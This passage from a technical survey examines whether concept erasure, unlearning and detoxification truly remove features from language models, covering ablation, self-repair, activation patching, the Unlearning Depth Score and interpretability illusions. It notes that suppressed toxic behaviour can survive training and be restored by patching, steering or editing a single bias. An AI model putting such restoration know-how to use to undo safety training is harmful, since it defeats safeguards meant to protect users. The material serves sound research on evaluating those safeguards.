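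Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in practice. They applied INLP to classifiers that had no reason to use the concept, because it never varied in their training data. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, they erased information about whether negation words were present. Accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated. In a synthetic dataset, stopping INLP early made the classifier depend more on the concept. They recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept, and rejecting the method if the classifier changes.

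LEACE does better in the example. The model still recognises every political text, although the common ones now lie 0.4 from its boundary instead of 1. A logistic regression trained to detect rudeness gives the same answer for every text, as LEACE guarantees. But the guarantee does not cover accuracy. A rule that guesses "rude" whenever the second coordinate is positive is still right for 80 of the 100 texts, because that coordinate identifies political texts, most of which are rude.

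The example also contains a leak that a probe on all the texts would miss. Among the 50 political texts, the rude ones sit at 0.4 on the second coordinate and the polite ones at 1.6, so anyone who knows the topic can read off rudeness perfectly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the task and the concept are associated. Suppose erasure did make rude and polite texts equal on average within each topic. The average gap between rude and polite texts overall would then be

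$$\beta\,(\mu_{1} - \mu_{0}),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average states of political and other texts, and $\beta$ is the share of rude texts that are political minus the share of polite texts that are, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Closing that gap as well requires $\mu_1 = \mu_0$, which erases the linear signal for politics. An eraser must therefore give up the linear task signal or leave the concept readable within each task label.

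He and colleagues found such leaks after LEACE in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. Their alternative equalises the averages within each task label, but the label itself still reveals something about the concept. Toxicity is associated with many topics and styles, so a researcher should report the effect of erasure within each of these as well as overall.

### Components that compensate

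Even a clean ablation can understate a component's importance if later components compensate for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a seven-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted token, with everything else fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

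Ablating a layer should have a total effect at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. But for most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one case, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when someone cut one off.

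McGrath and colleagues measured the response by adding up the changes in direct effect downstream of an ablated attention layer $k$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{l>k} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{attention}_l) + \sum_{l \ge k} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{MLP}_l).$$

The MLP sum starts at $k$ because each MLP follows the attention in its own layer. At middle layers, this response restored about 70% of the token's lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the response was not an adaptation to it.

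Part of the response to ablation came from MLP layers that normally reduce the predicted token's score, which Rushing and Nanda (2024) call erasure in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, leaving 0.3. Deleting the earlier component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Deleting the later component raises the score to 1.0. If training has suppressed a feature in this way, ablating the feature will make it look unimportant, while ablating the component that suppresses it will bring the behaviour back.

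Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a head's direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the score rose after the ablation.

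Some of this repair happens without any component responding. Before computing token scores, a transformer divides the final state by a measure of its size, in a step called LayerNorm. Deleting a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division leaves the remaining scores larger. If the divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and no other component responds, then

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

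If the score is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate, which they treat as only indicative, that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation changes the scale most, so they suggest avoiding it or freezing the LayerNorm divisor during the test.

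### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already responding to the ablated signal, and that the ablation only changes how much of it they receive.

They asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Let $a$ be such a neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $\bar{a}$ the midpoint. Holding the neuron at a value $v$ then gives a dose of

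$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\bar{a} - v)}{a' - a}.$$

The normal activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0, and the partner's activation −1. A standard ablation can reverse or amplify the signal instead of removing it. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal at twice its normal strength, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which doubles it. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can be far from zero for pairs whose activations differ little.

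Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A unit's intercept is what it contributes without the signal, and its slope is its response to the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Sixteen of these were relays, which have positive slopes and pass the signal on. The other 52 were counterweights, which have negative slopes and already opposed the signal before any ablation. If the signal is 1 in the normal model, a counterweight with an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of −2 contributes −1.5 there and +0.5 when the signal is removed. In an ablation study, this change would look like compensation for the lost signal, although the unit's response to the signal never changed.

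The slope is a more reliable sign of a counterweight than the contribution itself. A unit with an intercept of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing in the normal model and 1 at a dose of zero, so at those two doses it looks exactly like an idle backup. The straight line rules out a backup that stays off until the signal disappears and then switches on. Lines fitted to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model, though a gentle curve might fit too.

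The account fits erasure well, since erasers are counterweights, but it is less certain whether it covers the rest of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token position and chose units that promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. They did find the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, where seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights. They estimated the share due to normalisation at 4.5% at most, but they swapped activations between paired statements, which doesn't necessarily shrink the state as deletion does.

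If deleting a unit brings toxicity back in a detoxified model, that unit may have been opposing toxicity before the detoxification too. In the account, base models already had the same counterweights as the instruction-trained models. Only a control that repeats the ablation in the original model can show whether training created or strengthened the unit.

### When an ablation changes little

The interpretation of a null result depends first on whether the feature was active. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on the triggering inputs, zero ablation changes nothing. Later components then have nothing to compensate for, so self-repair cannot be hiding an effect, but the ablation also provides no evidence beyond the firing test.

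If the feature still fires but ablating it barely changes the output, each possible explanation calls for a different test. LayerNorm can hide part of the effect, and freezing its divisor reveals it. On the Hydra account, the feature may contribute a lot, but later layers compensate when it is removed. To test this, the researcher should compare the feature's direct and total effects and ablate the compensating layers as well. On the dose account, a single ablation shows the effect at only one strength. The researcher should try several strengths, because the effect could be small if the replacement value is close to the normal one or if components that oppose the feature weaken along with its signal.

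Redundancy is another possibility. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a toxic word, only deleting both removes it. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a milder case in Gemma 2 2B. Deleting several French latents together harmed the prediction of French text by more than the sum of their separate effects, so testing them one at a time would have underestimated their combined effect. The excess did not appear in other languages.

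An autoencoder can also miss part of the feature. It never reconstructs a state perfectly, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that no operation on latents can change the part left out. If the feature is still present in that part, deleting every relevant latent will not remove it. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that setting latents to zero was ineffective for unlearning and held them at negative values instead. These latents are never negative in normal use, so negative values push the model away from the feature and no longer test what happens without it.

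### Producing French and understanding it

A large ablation effect may be limited to one use of a feature. The 2026 paper *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* ablated a single French latent in Gemma 3 and tested production and comprehension separately. The model stopped producing French but still understood it, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, did not fall substantially. The paper concludes that such interventions change which outputs a model tends to produce but leave its knowledge intact.

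Recognising French in the input and preparing to write French are different computations, and the latent seems to matter mainly for writing. However, ablating one latent does not show how separate the two computations are. Comprehension could depend on other French latents, as the joint deletions in Gemma 2 2B suggest, or a weaker version of the same signal could be enough for it. Deleting the whole group of French latents would be a stronger test.

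The same applies to toxicity. A model that no longer writes insults may still recognise them, and its developer may well want it to, for example so that it can moderate comments. The researcher therefore has to apply the ablation, like a probe, to the state just before the model would write an insult, and measure what the model writes.

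## Patching activations between runs and between models

Unlike ablation, activation patching can show whether training bypassed a silent neuron or dismantled it. The researcher supplies a state that used to activate the neuron, and the neuron fires only if it still works.

### Two inputs or two models

The basic version uses one model and two inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores the state of one component, then runs it on the second prompt and replaces that component's state with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

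For a toxic feature, the two inputs would be a triggering prompt and a harmless one. Patching between them in the original model shows which states carry the feature. In the trained model, patching shows whether the output still depends on any difference between that model's own states for the two prompts, but it can fail to detect a bypassed feature. For example, in the two-coordinate network with shifted states, the triggering input produces the state (0.4, 0.3). Neither input now produces a state that activates the toxic neuron, so copying this state into the harmless run leaves the neuron inactive.

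A state that a model lacks has to come from another model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same input and copies activations from one to the other. The researchers gave Llama-7B sentences that placed seven objects in seven boxes, then asked what one of the boxes contained. Llama answered 66% of these questions correctly, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82%. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into the matching attention heads of Llama improved its answers.

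This worked because fine-tuning had left the two models' internal representations similar enough to exchange. Networks trained from different random starting points would rarely meet that condition, since the same coordinate can mean different things in each. A detoxified model and its original are much more likely to be compatible. A researcher can check this by exchanging the two models' activations on harmless text, which should barely change the output if they are compatible.

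### What each direction tests

Copying activations from the original model into the trained model tests whether the trained model's later components still work. Copying in the other direction tests whether the information still arrives in a form that the original model's later components can use. The earlier experiment used this second kind of patch, setting 256 toxic neurons in the original models to their average post-DPO activations.

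The two-coordinate network from the worked example shows why it helps to patch in both directions. Patching the old triggering state into the trained model reactivates its neuron if training shifted the states, but not if training set the key to zero. In the reverse patch, the shifted state leaves the old model's neuron inactive, while the state from the zero-key model, which is still (0.9, 0.3), activates it.

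| Old state in the trained model | New state in the old model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour returns | Behaviour disappears | Training changed what arrives, and the later machinery still works |
| Behaviour stays absent | Behaviour persists | The information arrives, but training changed the later machinery |
| Behaviour stays absent | Behaviour disappears | Training changed both, or the two models no longer share a code |
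| Behaviour returns | Behaviour persists | The old version of either part is enough, or other positions supply what is missing |

The conclusion also depends on which layer is patched. At the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow the patch. If training did not change these, the old state restores the old answer, whatever training changed in the earlier layers. A patch at an early layer tests much more of the trained model, because the model has to do most of the computation itself.

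*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes patching from a model before unlearning into the same model afterwards. The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to unlearn facts, using either DPO or gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the target data with ordinary training on the rest. They then tried to recover the facts by restoring the neurons' original activations or, in a separate experiment, their original value vectors. According to Lee, Kim and Jo's summary, unlearning had changed the activations of MLP neurons in the final layers but left their value vectors, and the knowledge stored there, intact. GPT-2's toxic neurons showed the same pattern after DPO.

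An old state can restore a behaviour even if the trained model has kept nothing specific to that behaviour. *TULIP* (2026) separates forming a fact, which happens in earlier layers, from reading it out. Its experiments copy states from a model that has learned a fact into one that never did. Past a certain layer, which varies widely between inputs, the second model reads out the fact just as well as the first, so a general mechanism for turning states into words is enough from there. The image model fine-tuned without birds behaved similarly, recognising them once its features moved towards the original model's values.

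A researcher should therefore patch the same old states into a retain-only model. If the old state at a given layer restores the behaviour in the trained model but not in the retain-only model, that is evidence of bypassing.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) is based on patching in the other direction, from the new model into the old. Lee, Kim and Jo compute it from three models: the full model, which learned the target data; a retain-only model; and the unlearned model. The full model always receives the patch because it can decode the target knowledge if the patched state contains it.

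Their test questions are about invented authors. They split each correct answer into an opening, such as "The author's full name is", and the part that requires knowledge, here "Hsiao Yun-Hwa". They feed the model the whole answer at once and record the log-probability of each token in the second part, given the correct text before it. The models don't generate any text, so differences in wording can't affect the score.

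In stage one, they replace the full model's residual stream after layer $l$ with the retain-only model's. They do this only at the positions that predict the $T$ tokens of interest, and measure the average drop in log-probability:

$$\Delta^{(1)}_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t^{\mathrm{full}} - s_{t,l}^{\mathrm{ret}}\right).$$

Here $s_t^{\mathrm{full}}$ is the log-probability without a patch and $s_{t,l}^{\mathrm{ret}}$ is the log-probability with one. A large drop means the full model's state at this layer contains something missing from the retain-only model's state. The score excludes layers with a drop of 0.05 or less. In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, this leaves about 11 layers per question on average. Six of the 400 questions have no layers left, so they are excluded too.

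Stage two repeats the procedure with states from the unlearned model, giving a drop $\Delta^{(2)}_l$. The erasure ratio compares the two drops, and the score is their average weighted by the stage-one drop:

$$r_l = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta^{(2)}_l}{\Delta^{(1)}_l},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad \mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l}.$$

Clipping sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. The model's overall score is the average over questions.

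Suppose two layers pass the threshold, with stage-one drops of 2.0 and 1.0 and stage-two drops of 0.5 and 0.9. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.9. The score is (2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.9) / 3.0, or about 0.47, whereas an unweighted average would be 0.58. The score is lower because the first layer carried twice as much of the knowledge as the second and still has most of it, while the second layer looks almost erased.

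If the second layer's stage-two drop were 2.5, clipping would reduce its ratio to 1 and the score would be 0.5. Without clipping, the score would be 1.0 despite the knowledge left in the first layer. With clipping, however, a model that training has ruined can score 1, the same as one that has forgotten cleanly, so Lee, Kim and Jo advise checking general abilities alongside the score.

Stage one also deals with part of the problem that *TULIP* raises. The full model has learned the answer, and its later layers can retrieve it from unpatched positions, such as the author's name. A patched-in state could then appear to contain the answer when it doesn't. If later layers can make up for the retain-only model's state in this way, the stage-one drop will be small, so the layer will get little or no weight.

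### Checking the scale

Lee, Kim and Jo checked the scale by scoring Llama models of three sizes trained without some of the target data. They used the model trained on none of that data as the stage-one reference.

| Share of target data the model had not seen | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

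The last row had to be 1 because the model tested was also the reference, so both stages used the same states. The middle rows are real tests, and their scores are close to the shares of unseen data. However, a model that has seen half of the authors knows some facts and not others. The result therefore supports using the average score to estimate how many facts are missing, but it doesn't establish that a half-erased fact scores 0.5.

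Scores for individual questions can differ greatly within one model. Lee, Kim and Jo examined a model trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about the target authors. Its average score was 0.076, but yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624 and every other type less than 0.05. They suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes-or-no answer and so changes the internal states more deeply, while for a name or a book title it changes only the output. A low average may therefore hide a group of facts on which unlearning went much further, although there were only 21 yes-or-no questions.

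Stage one can't be used for toxicity because there is no agreed retain-only model, but stage two can be used alone. Across 150 unlearned models, the average stage-two drop ranked the models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994). For detoxified models, such a drop could show which of several methods changed the states most, but not whether any of them had reached the level of a model that never learned the behaviour.

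### Encodings that the old model cannot read

Because UDS uses the full model to read the states, it could count a change in encoding as erasure. Suppose training swaps the two coordinates throughout the two-coordinate network. The triggering state becomes (0.3, 0.9) and the toxic neuron's key becomes (0, 1). The neuron still fires at 0.4, and the model is as toxic as before. But the key in the full model is still (1, 0), so the swapped state gives a pre-activation of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the neuron does not fire. If it also does not fire on a retain-only state, the erasure ratio is 1 even though the trained model has lost nothing.

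The shifted network gets the same ratio, even though its neuron is only bypassed. When the key is zero, the ratio is 0 even though the machinery is gone, because the information still arrives in its old form. The score therefore measures whether the old model can use the information in the new states, and does not directly measure what the trained model's own later layers do.

Lee, Kim and Jo argue that UDS can handle distorted encodings because the full model's remaining layers can realign the states. They compare it with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate state directly by the model's output matrix to see which words score highest. For one question whose answer was "historical fiction", they scored a model trained by DPO to prefer "I don't know". The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 and indicated full erasure at the layers they list from 7 to 13. UDS gave 0.209, with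 no ratio above 0.230 at those layers. The two methods matched exactly at the last layer, because no later layers remain to realign the states.

The example shows that later layers can use states that the output matrix alone can't decode, but it covers only one question. The full model was never trained on the unlearned model's states, so there is no reason to expect it to correct an arbitrary rotation. Ordinary fine-tuning may change how the states encode information too little for this to matter. The risk is greater with methods such as RMU, which push hidden states towards a random target.

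A low UDS is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. If the old model still gives the right answer, and the retain-only state would have prevented it, the new state must contain useful information. If the old model fails, the researcher can fit a linear map from the new states to the old ones on unrelated text, then patch in the mapped states. This is equivalent to refitting a probe. The text has to be unrelated so that the map can't learn the missing answers.

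### How patching a direction can mislead

So far each patch has replaced a whole state, which may carry many features at once. To isolate one, researchers often patch only a direction. If $v$ has length one, patching from run A into run B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training $v$ until the patch makes the model answer as though it had received the other input.

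Makelov and colleagues show how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. They build a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The output always equals the input, and the signal travels through the third unit. They call the first unit disconnected because it varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

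Suppose the network receives 1, and we patch in parts of the hidden state from a run on 5.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

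Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives the right output without changing the third unit. The disconnected unit's activation differs between the inputs, and the patch uses this difference to activate the dormant unit. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Earlier work had found no significant role for this layer in the task. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching all of the layer's neurons increased it by 8%.

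To explain the difference, they split the direction into a part that the layer's output weights map to zero and a part that affects the layer's output. GPT-2 small's MLP layers have 3,072 neurons but write to a stream of 768 coordinates, so the weights map at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Patching only the part that affects the output reduced the preference by 13.5%, so most of the effect depended on the part that can't influence the output by itself.

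Patching a direction in the residual stream worked much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now usually favoured the wrong name. The direction's readable part, here the part that three attention heads known to copy the name could use, reduced the preference by 127.5% on its own. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it, whereas a signal can go around an MLP layer.

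### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a network's activations normally vary in some directions that later weights ignore, and that a genuine representation need not avoid those directions.

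They also apply the splitting test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the readable part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the test makes a genuine direction look illusory.

This calculation depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues scale it back to length one before patching along it. The output is then 5 and the third unit passes, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make it look worse. The illusory direction passes too, because the network's single output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the readable parts of both candidates point along it. The small network shows how the effect arises, but it can't validate the test. The comparison in GPT-2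 is more informative because its MLP output has hundreds of dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP result in GPT-2 shows much. The patch reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% in the model's preference for that name without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that accounts for half of the preference would matter.

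A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is weaker because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer.

The remaining disagreement is about how to interpret the results. The MLP layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel each other, and patching one direction would then separate them. In the small network, the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) form such a pair. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues doubt that exact cancellation is common. They also found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions exist whether or not the layer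 learned anything in training.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show how to measure the problem, but they don't settle what to call it. Published studies often report a larger effect for a learned direction than for the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove when this can happen to first order, meaning for changes small enough that the output responds almost linearly.

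Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' states and $w$ the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. Patching the whole state changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$. Patching along a direction $d_j$ of length one changes it by $(w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta)$. For a full set of directions at right angles to one another,

$$\sum_j (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta .$$

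The effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together move the output in the opposite direction. This is exact in the three-unit network because the network is linear. Patching (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, patching (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and patching the third unit raises it by 4, which adds up to the whole state's effect of 4.

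Patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, as happens when $\Delta$ = (1, 0) and $w$ = (1, 1). Patching the whole state then has an effect of 1, patching the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching the direction at right angles to that one has an effect of −0.207. The halfway patch moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the inputs don't differ, and patching the other direction as well would cancel this movement. If $w$ is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect but patching the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the simplest form of the illusion.

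DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to select directions that have a larger effect when patched than the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the final state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Across 14 models, some direction could exceed the whole state's effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task. DAS found such a direction in 1,096 of them, with a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole state's, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to target the whole state's effect, the result was typically within 3% of that effect.

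In six smaller models, DAS also had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations inside the network. At 4,300 locations, patching the learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, but under the standard interpretation, these locations would still count as places where the network uses the feature.

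Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a three-step check. The researcher first patches the whole state at the same location, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and takes the largest effect as a reference. The researcher then divides the learned direction's effect by this reference. A ratio above one shows how much of the effect comes from the choice of direction. Finally, if the direction has an effect but the whole state doesn't, the researcher doesn't count the result as evidence that the network uses that location.

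In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified a film review containing the words "I cherished it". Patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 shifted the classification by 0.10 of the amount that changing the entire review would. Patching just the learned direction shifted it by 0.86, 8.5 times as much. When the researchers held later attention patterns fixed, the direction's effect fell to 0.09, so most of the extra effect came from changing how later positions attended to the word.

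A ratio of one doesn't prove that a direction is genuine. In the three-unit network, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so the direction passes the ratio check. This check detects inflated effects, while the splitting test checks for reliance on disconnected parts, so a direction can fail one and pass the other.

### Dormant pathways and bypassed features

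A patch that activates a dormant pathway gives the wrong answer about what a model now uses. But a researcher testing whether training bypassed a feature is looking for a dormant pathway, because bypassed machinery is intact but unused.

The toxic neuron in the shifted network is dormant in this sense. It fires when the first coordinate reaches 0.5, but that coordinate is 0.4 on the triggering input and −0.7 on the harmless one. Suppose the inputs also differ by 4 along a third coordinate that doesn't affect the neuron. Copying the whole triggering state into the harmless run still gives a first coordinate of 0.4, so the neuron doesn't fire. But a patch along the sum of the first and third coordinates raises the first to 1.85, and the neuron fires. Tanyel and Ayvaz's check would correctly show that the trained network doesn't use the neuron on these inputs, but the neuron is still there.

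However, activating a pathway that produces the behaviour doesn't show that it is the original pathway. If even a layer with random weights has directions that change the output, then a network that never learned to be toxic will have them too. With enough freedom, DAS might find one that makes this network write an insult. The researcher therefore has to run the same search on a retain-only model and check that the patch acts through the components that produced the behaviour before training.

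Patching in a whole state from the original model on the same triggering input is safer, because that state wasn't optimized to have a large effect and the old machinery is known to have responded to it. Comparing its effect in the trained and retain-only models then distinguishes surviving machinery from a general ability to read out a state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz see a similar danger in safety training. Training that rewards the absence of a behaviour may suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use for that behaviour, leaving the original route in place. They pose this as an open question because their measurements cover only patching in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions or refuse.

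## Bringing the feature back by steering or by editing a few parameters

Patching in a state from the original model can restore a behaviour, but that state may already contain the missing feature, so a much smaller change is a stronger test. If changing one bias, or adding the same vector to every state (steering), brings the behaviour back, most of the mechanism behind it probably survived training. One such test multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons in GPT-2 by ten.

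We can infer that the feature was bypassed rather than removed only if the steering or edit could not have supplied the feature itself. The change should also restore the response to triggering inputs and not to others, and it should not produce the response in a model that never had the feature.

In the two-coordinate network, steering can meet these conditions or break them. Adding (0.5, 0) to every state before the toxic neuron reverses the shift that training introduced. Adding three times as much makes the neuron fire on the harmless input too. Adding the neuron's value vector downstream of the neuron makes the network produce the toxic word whether or not the neuron works.

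| Steering | States shifted by (−0.5, 0) | Key set to (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Add (0.5, 0) before the neuron | Fires at 0.4, on the triggering input only | Silent |
| Add (1.5, 0) before the neuron | Fires on both inputs, at 1.4 and 0.3 | Silent |
| Add the value vector after the neuron | Toxic word promoted on both inputs | Toxic word promoted on both inputs |

Only the first edit is good evidence that training bypassed the neuron. The third would work equally well in a network that had never learned the behaviour.

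### Restoring one bias in an autoencoder

Samanta and colleagues tested a one-number edit in the small autoencoders described at the start. The input $x$ has 16 features. Each is present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. The network compresses them into four numbers and reconstructs them:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b).$$

With 16 features in four dimensions, some must share directions. In the 100 models where A and B shared an axis, the researchers had fixed the encoder $E$ to arrange this. They trained the decoder to reconstruct all the features, then continued training with a penalty on output B:

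$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + \hat{x}_B^2\right].$$

They measured detection of B by AUROC, the probability that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is wrong more often than right.

The penalty made output B zero on almost every input, and its AUROC was 0.505. Restoring only the saved bias of output B, a single number, raised the AUROC to 0.815. In a parallel set of 30 models, the AUROC was 0.853 before the penalty and 0.820 after the bias was restored, so the edit recovered most of the original ranking. However, at a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1% of inputs without B, the restored output in the 100 models caught only 35.5% of inputs with B.

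A bias adds the same number on every input, so the information that distinguishes inputs with B from inputs without it came from the weights. If $q$ measures how strongly B raises its own score, an input containing only B at strength $m$ has the score $qm + b_B$ before the ReLU, and an input containing only A has $-qm + b_B$. In all 100 models, $q$ was still positive after the penalty.

Suppose $q$ is 1, the suppressed bias is −1.2 and both features have strength 0.5. B then scores −0.7 and A scores −1.7, and the ReLU sets both to zero. Restoring the bias to −0.1 raises B to 0.4 and A to −0.6, so only B passes the ReLU. Taking the absolute values of the suppressed scores instead gives 0.7 for B and 1.7 for A, which reverses their order and explains that edit's AUROC of 0.159. The same edit also produced an average B output of 0.766 on empty inputs.

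Restoring the bias does not always make B recoverable when A and B appear together, because their contributions partly cancel. For example, A at 0.6 with B at 0.3 produces the same hidden state as A alone at 0.3, so no decoder can recover B's value correctly in both cases.

A decoder that had never learned B would make a good control. The encoder would be the same, since the researchers set it by hand, but the decoder's weights for B would be random. The gain $q$ would then be negative about as often as positive, and when it was negative, the ranking would be reversed and no bias could correct it.

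Samanta and colleagues also tried a bias edit in a small transformer, where it raised the average probability of a suppressed token from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They don't count this as recovery, because raising a token's bias always raises its probability.

### Removing a direction that two features share

Projecting B's direction out of the hidden state also gets rid of B, but in these models it removes A as well. The projection raised the mean squared error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0457, and LEACE raised it to 0.0440. Suppressing B in the decoder left the error at 0.0203.

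The damage depends on the cosine $\rho$ between A's direction $u$ and B's direction $v$. If both have length one, projecting out $v$ leaves $u$ with length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is zero when $u$ and $v$ are opposite.

A different linear map $P$ could keep A intact and still delete B, as long as the directions are not exactly parallel or opposite. The cost is amplification. We can write

$$u = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s,$$

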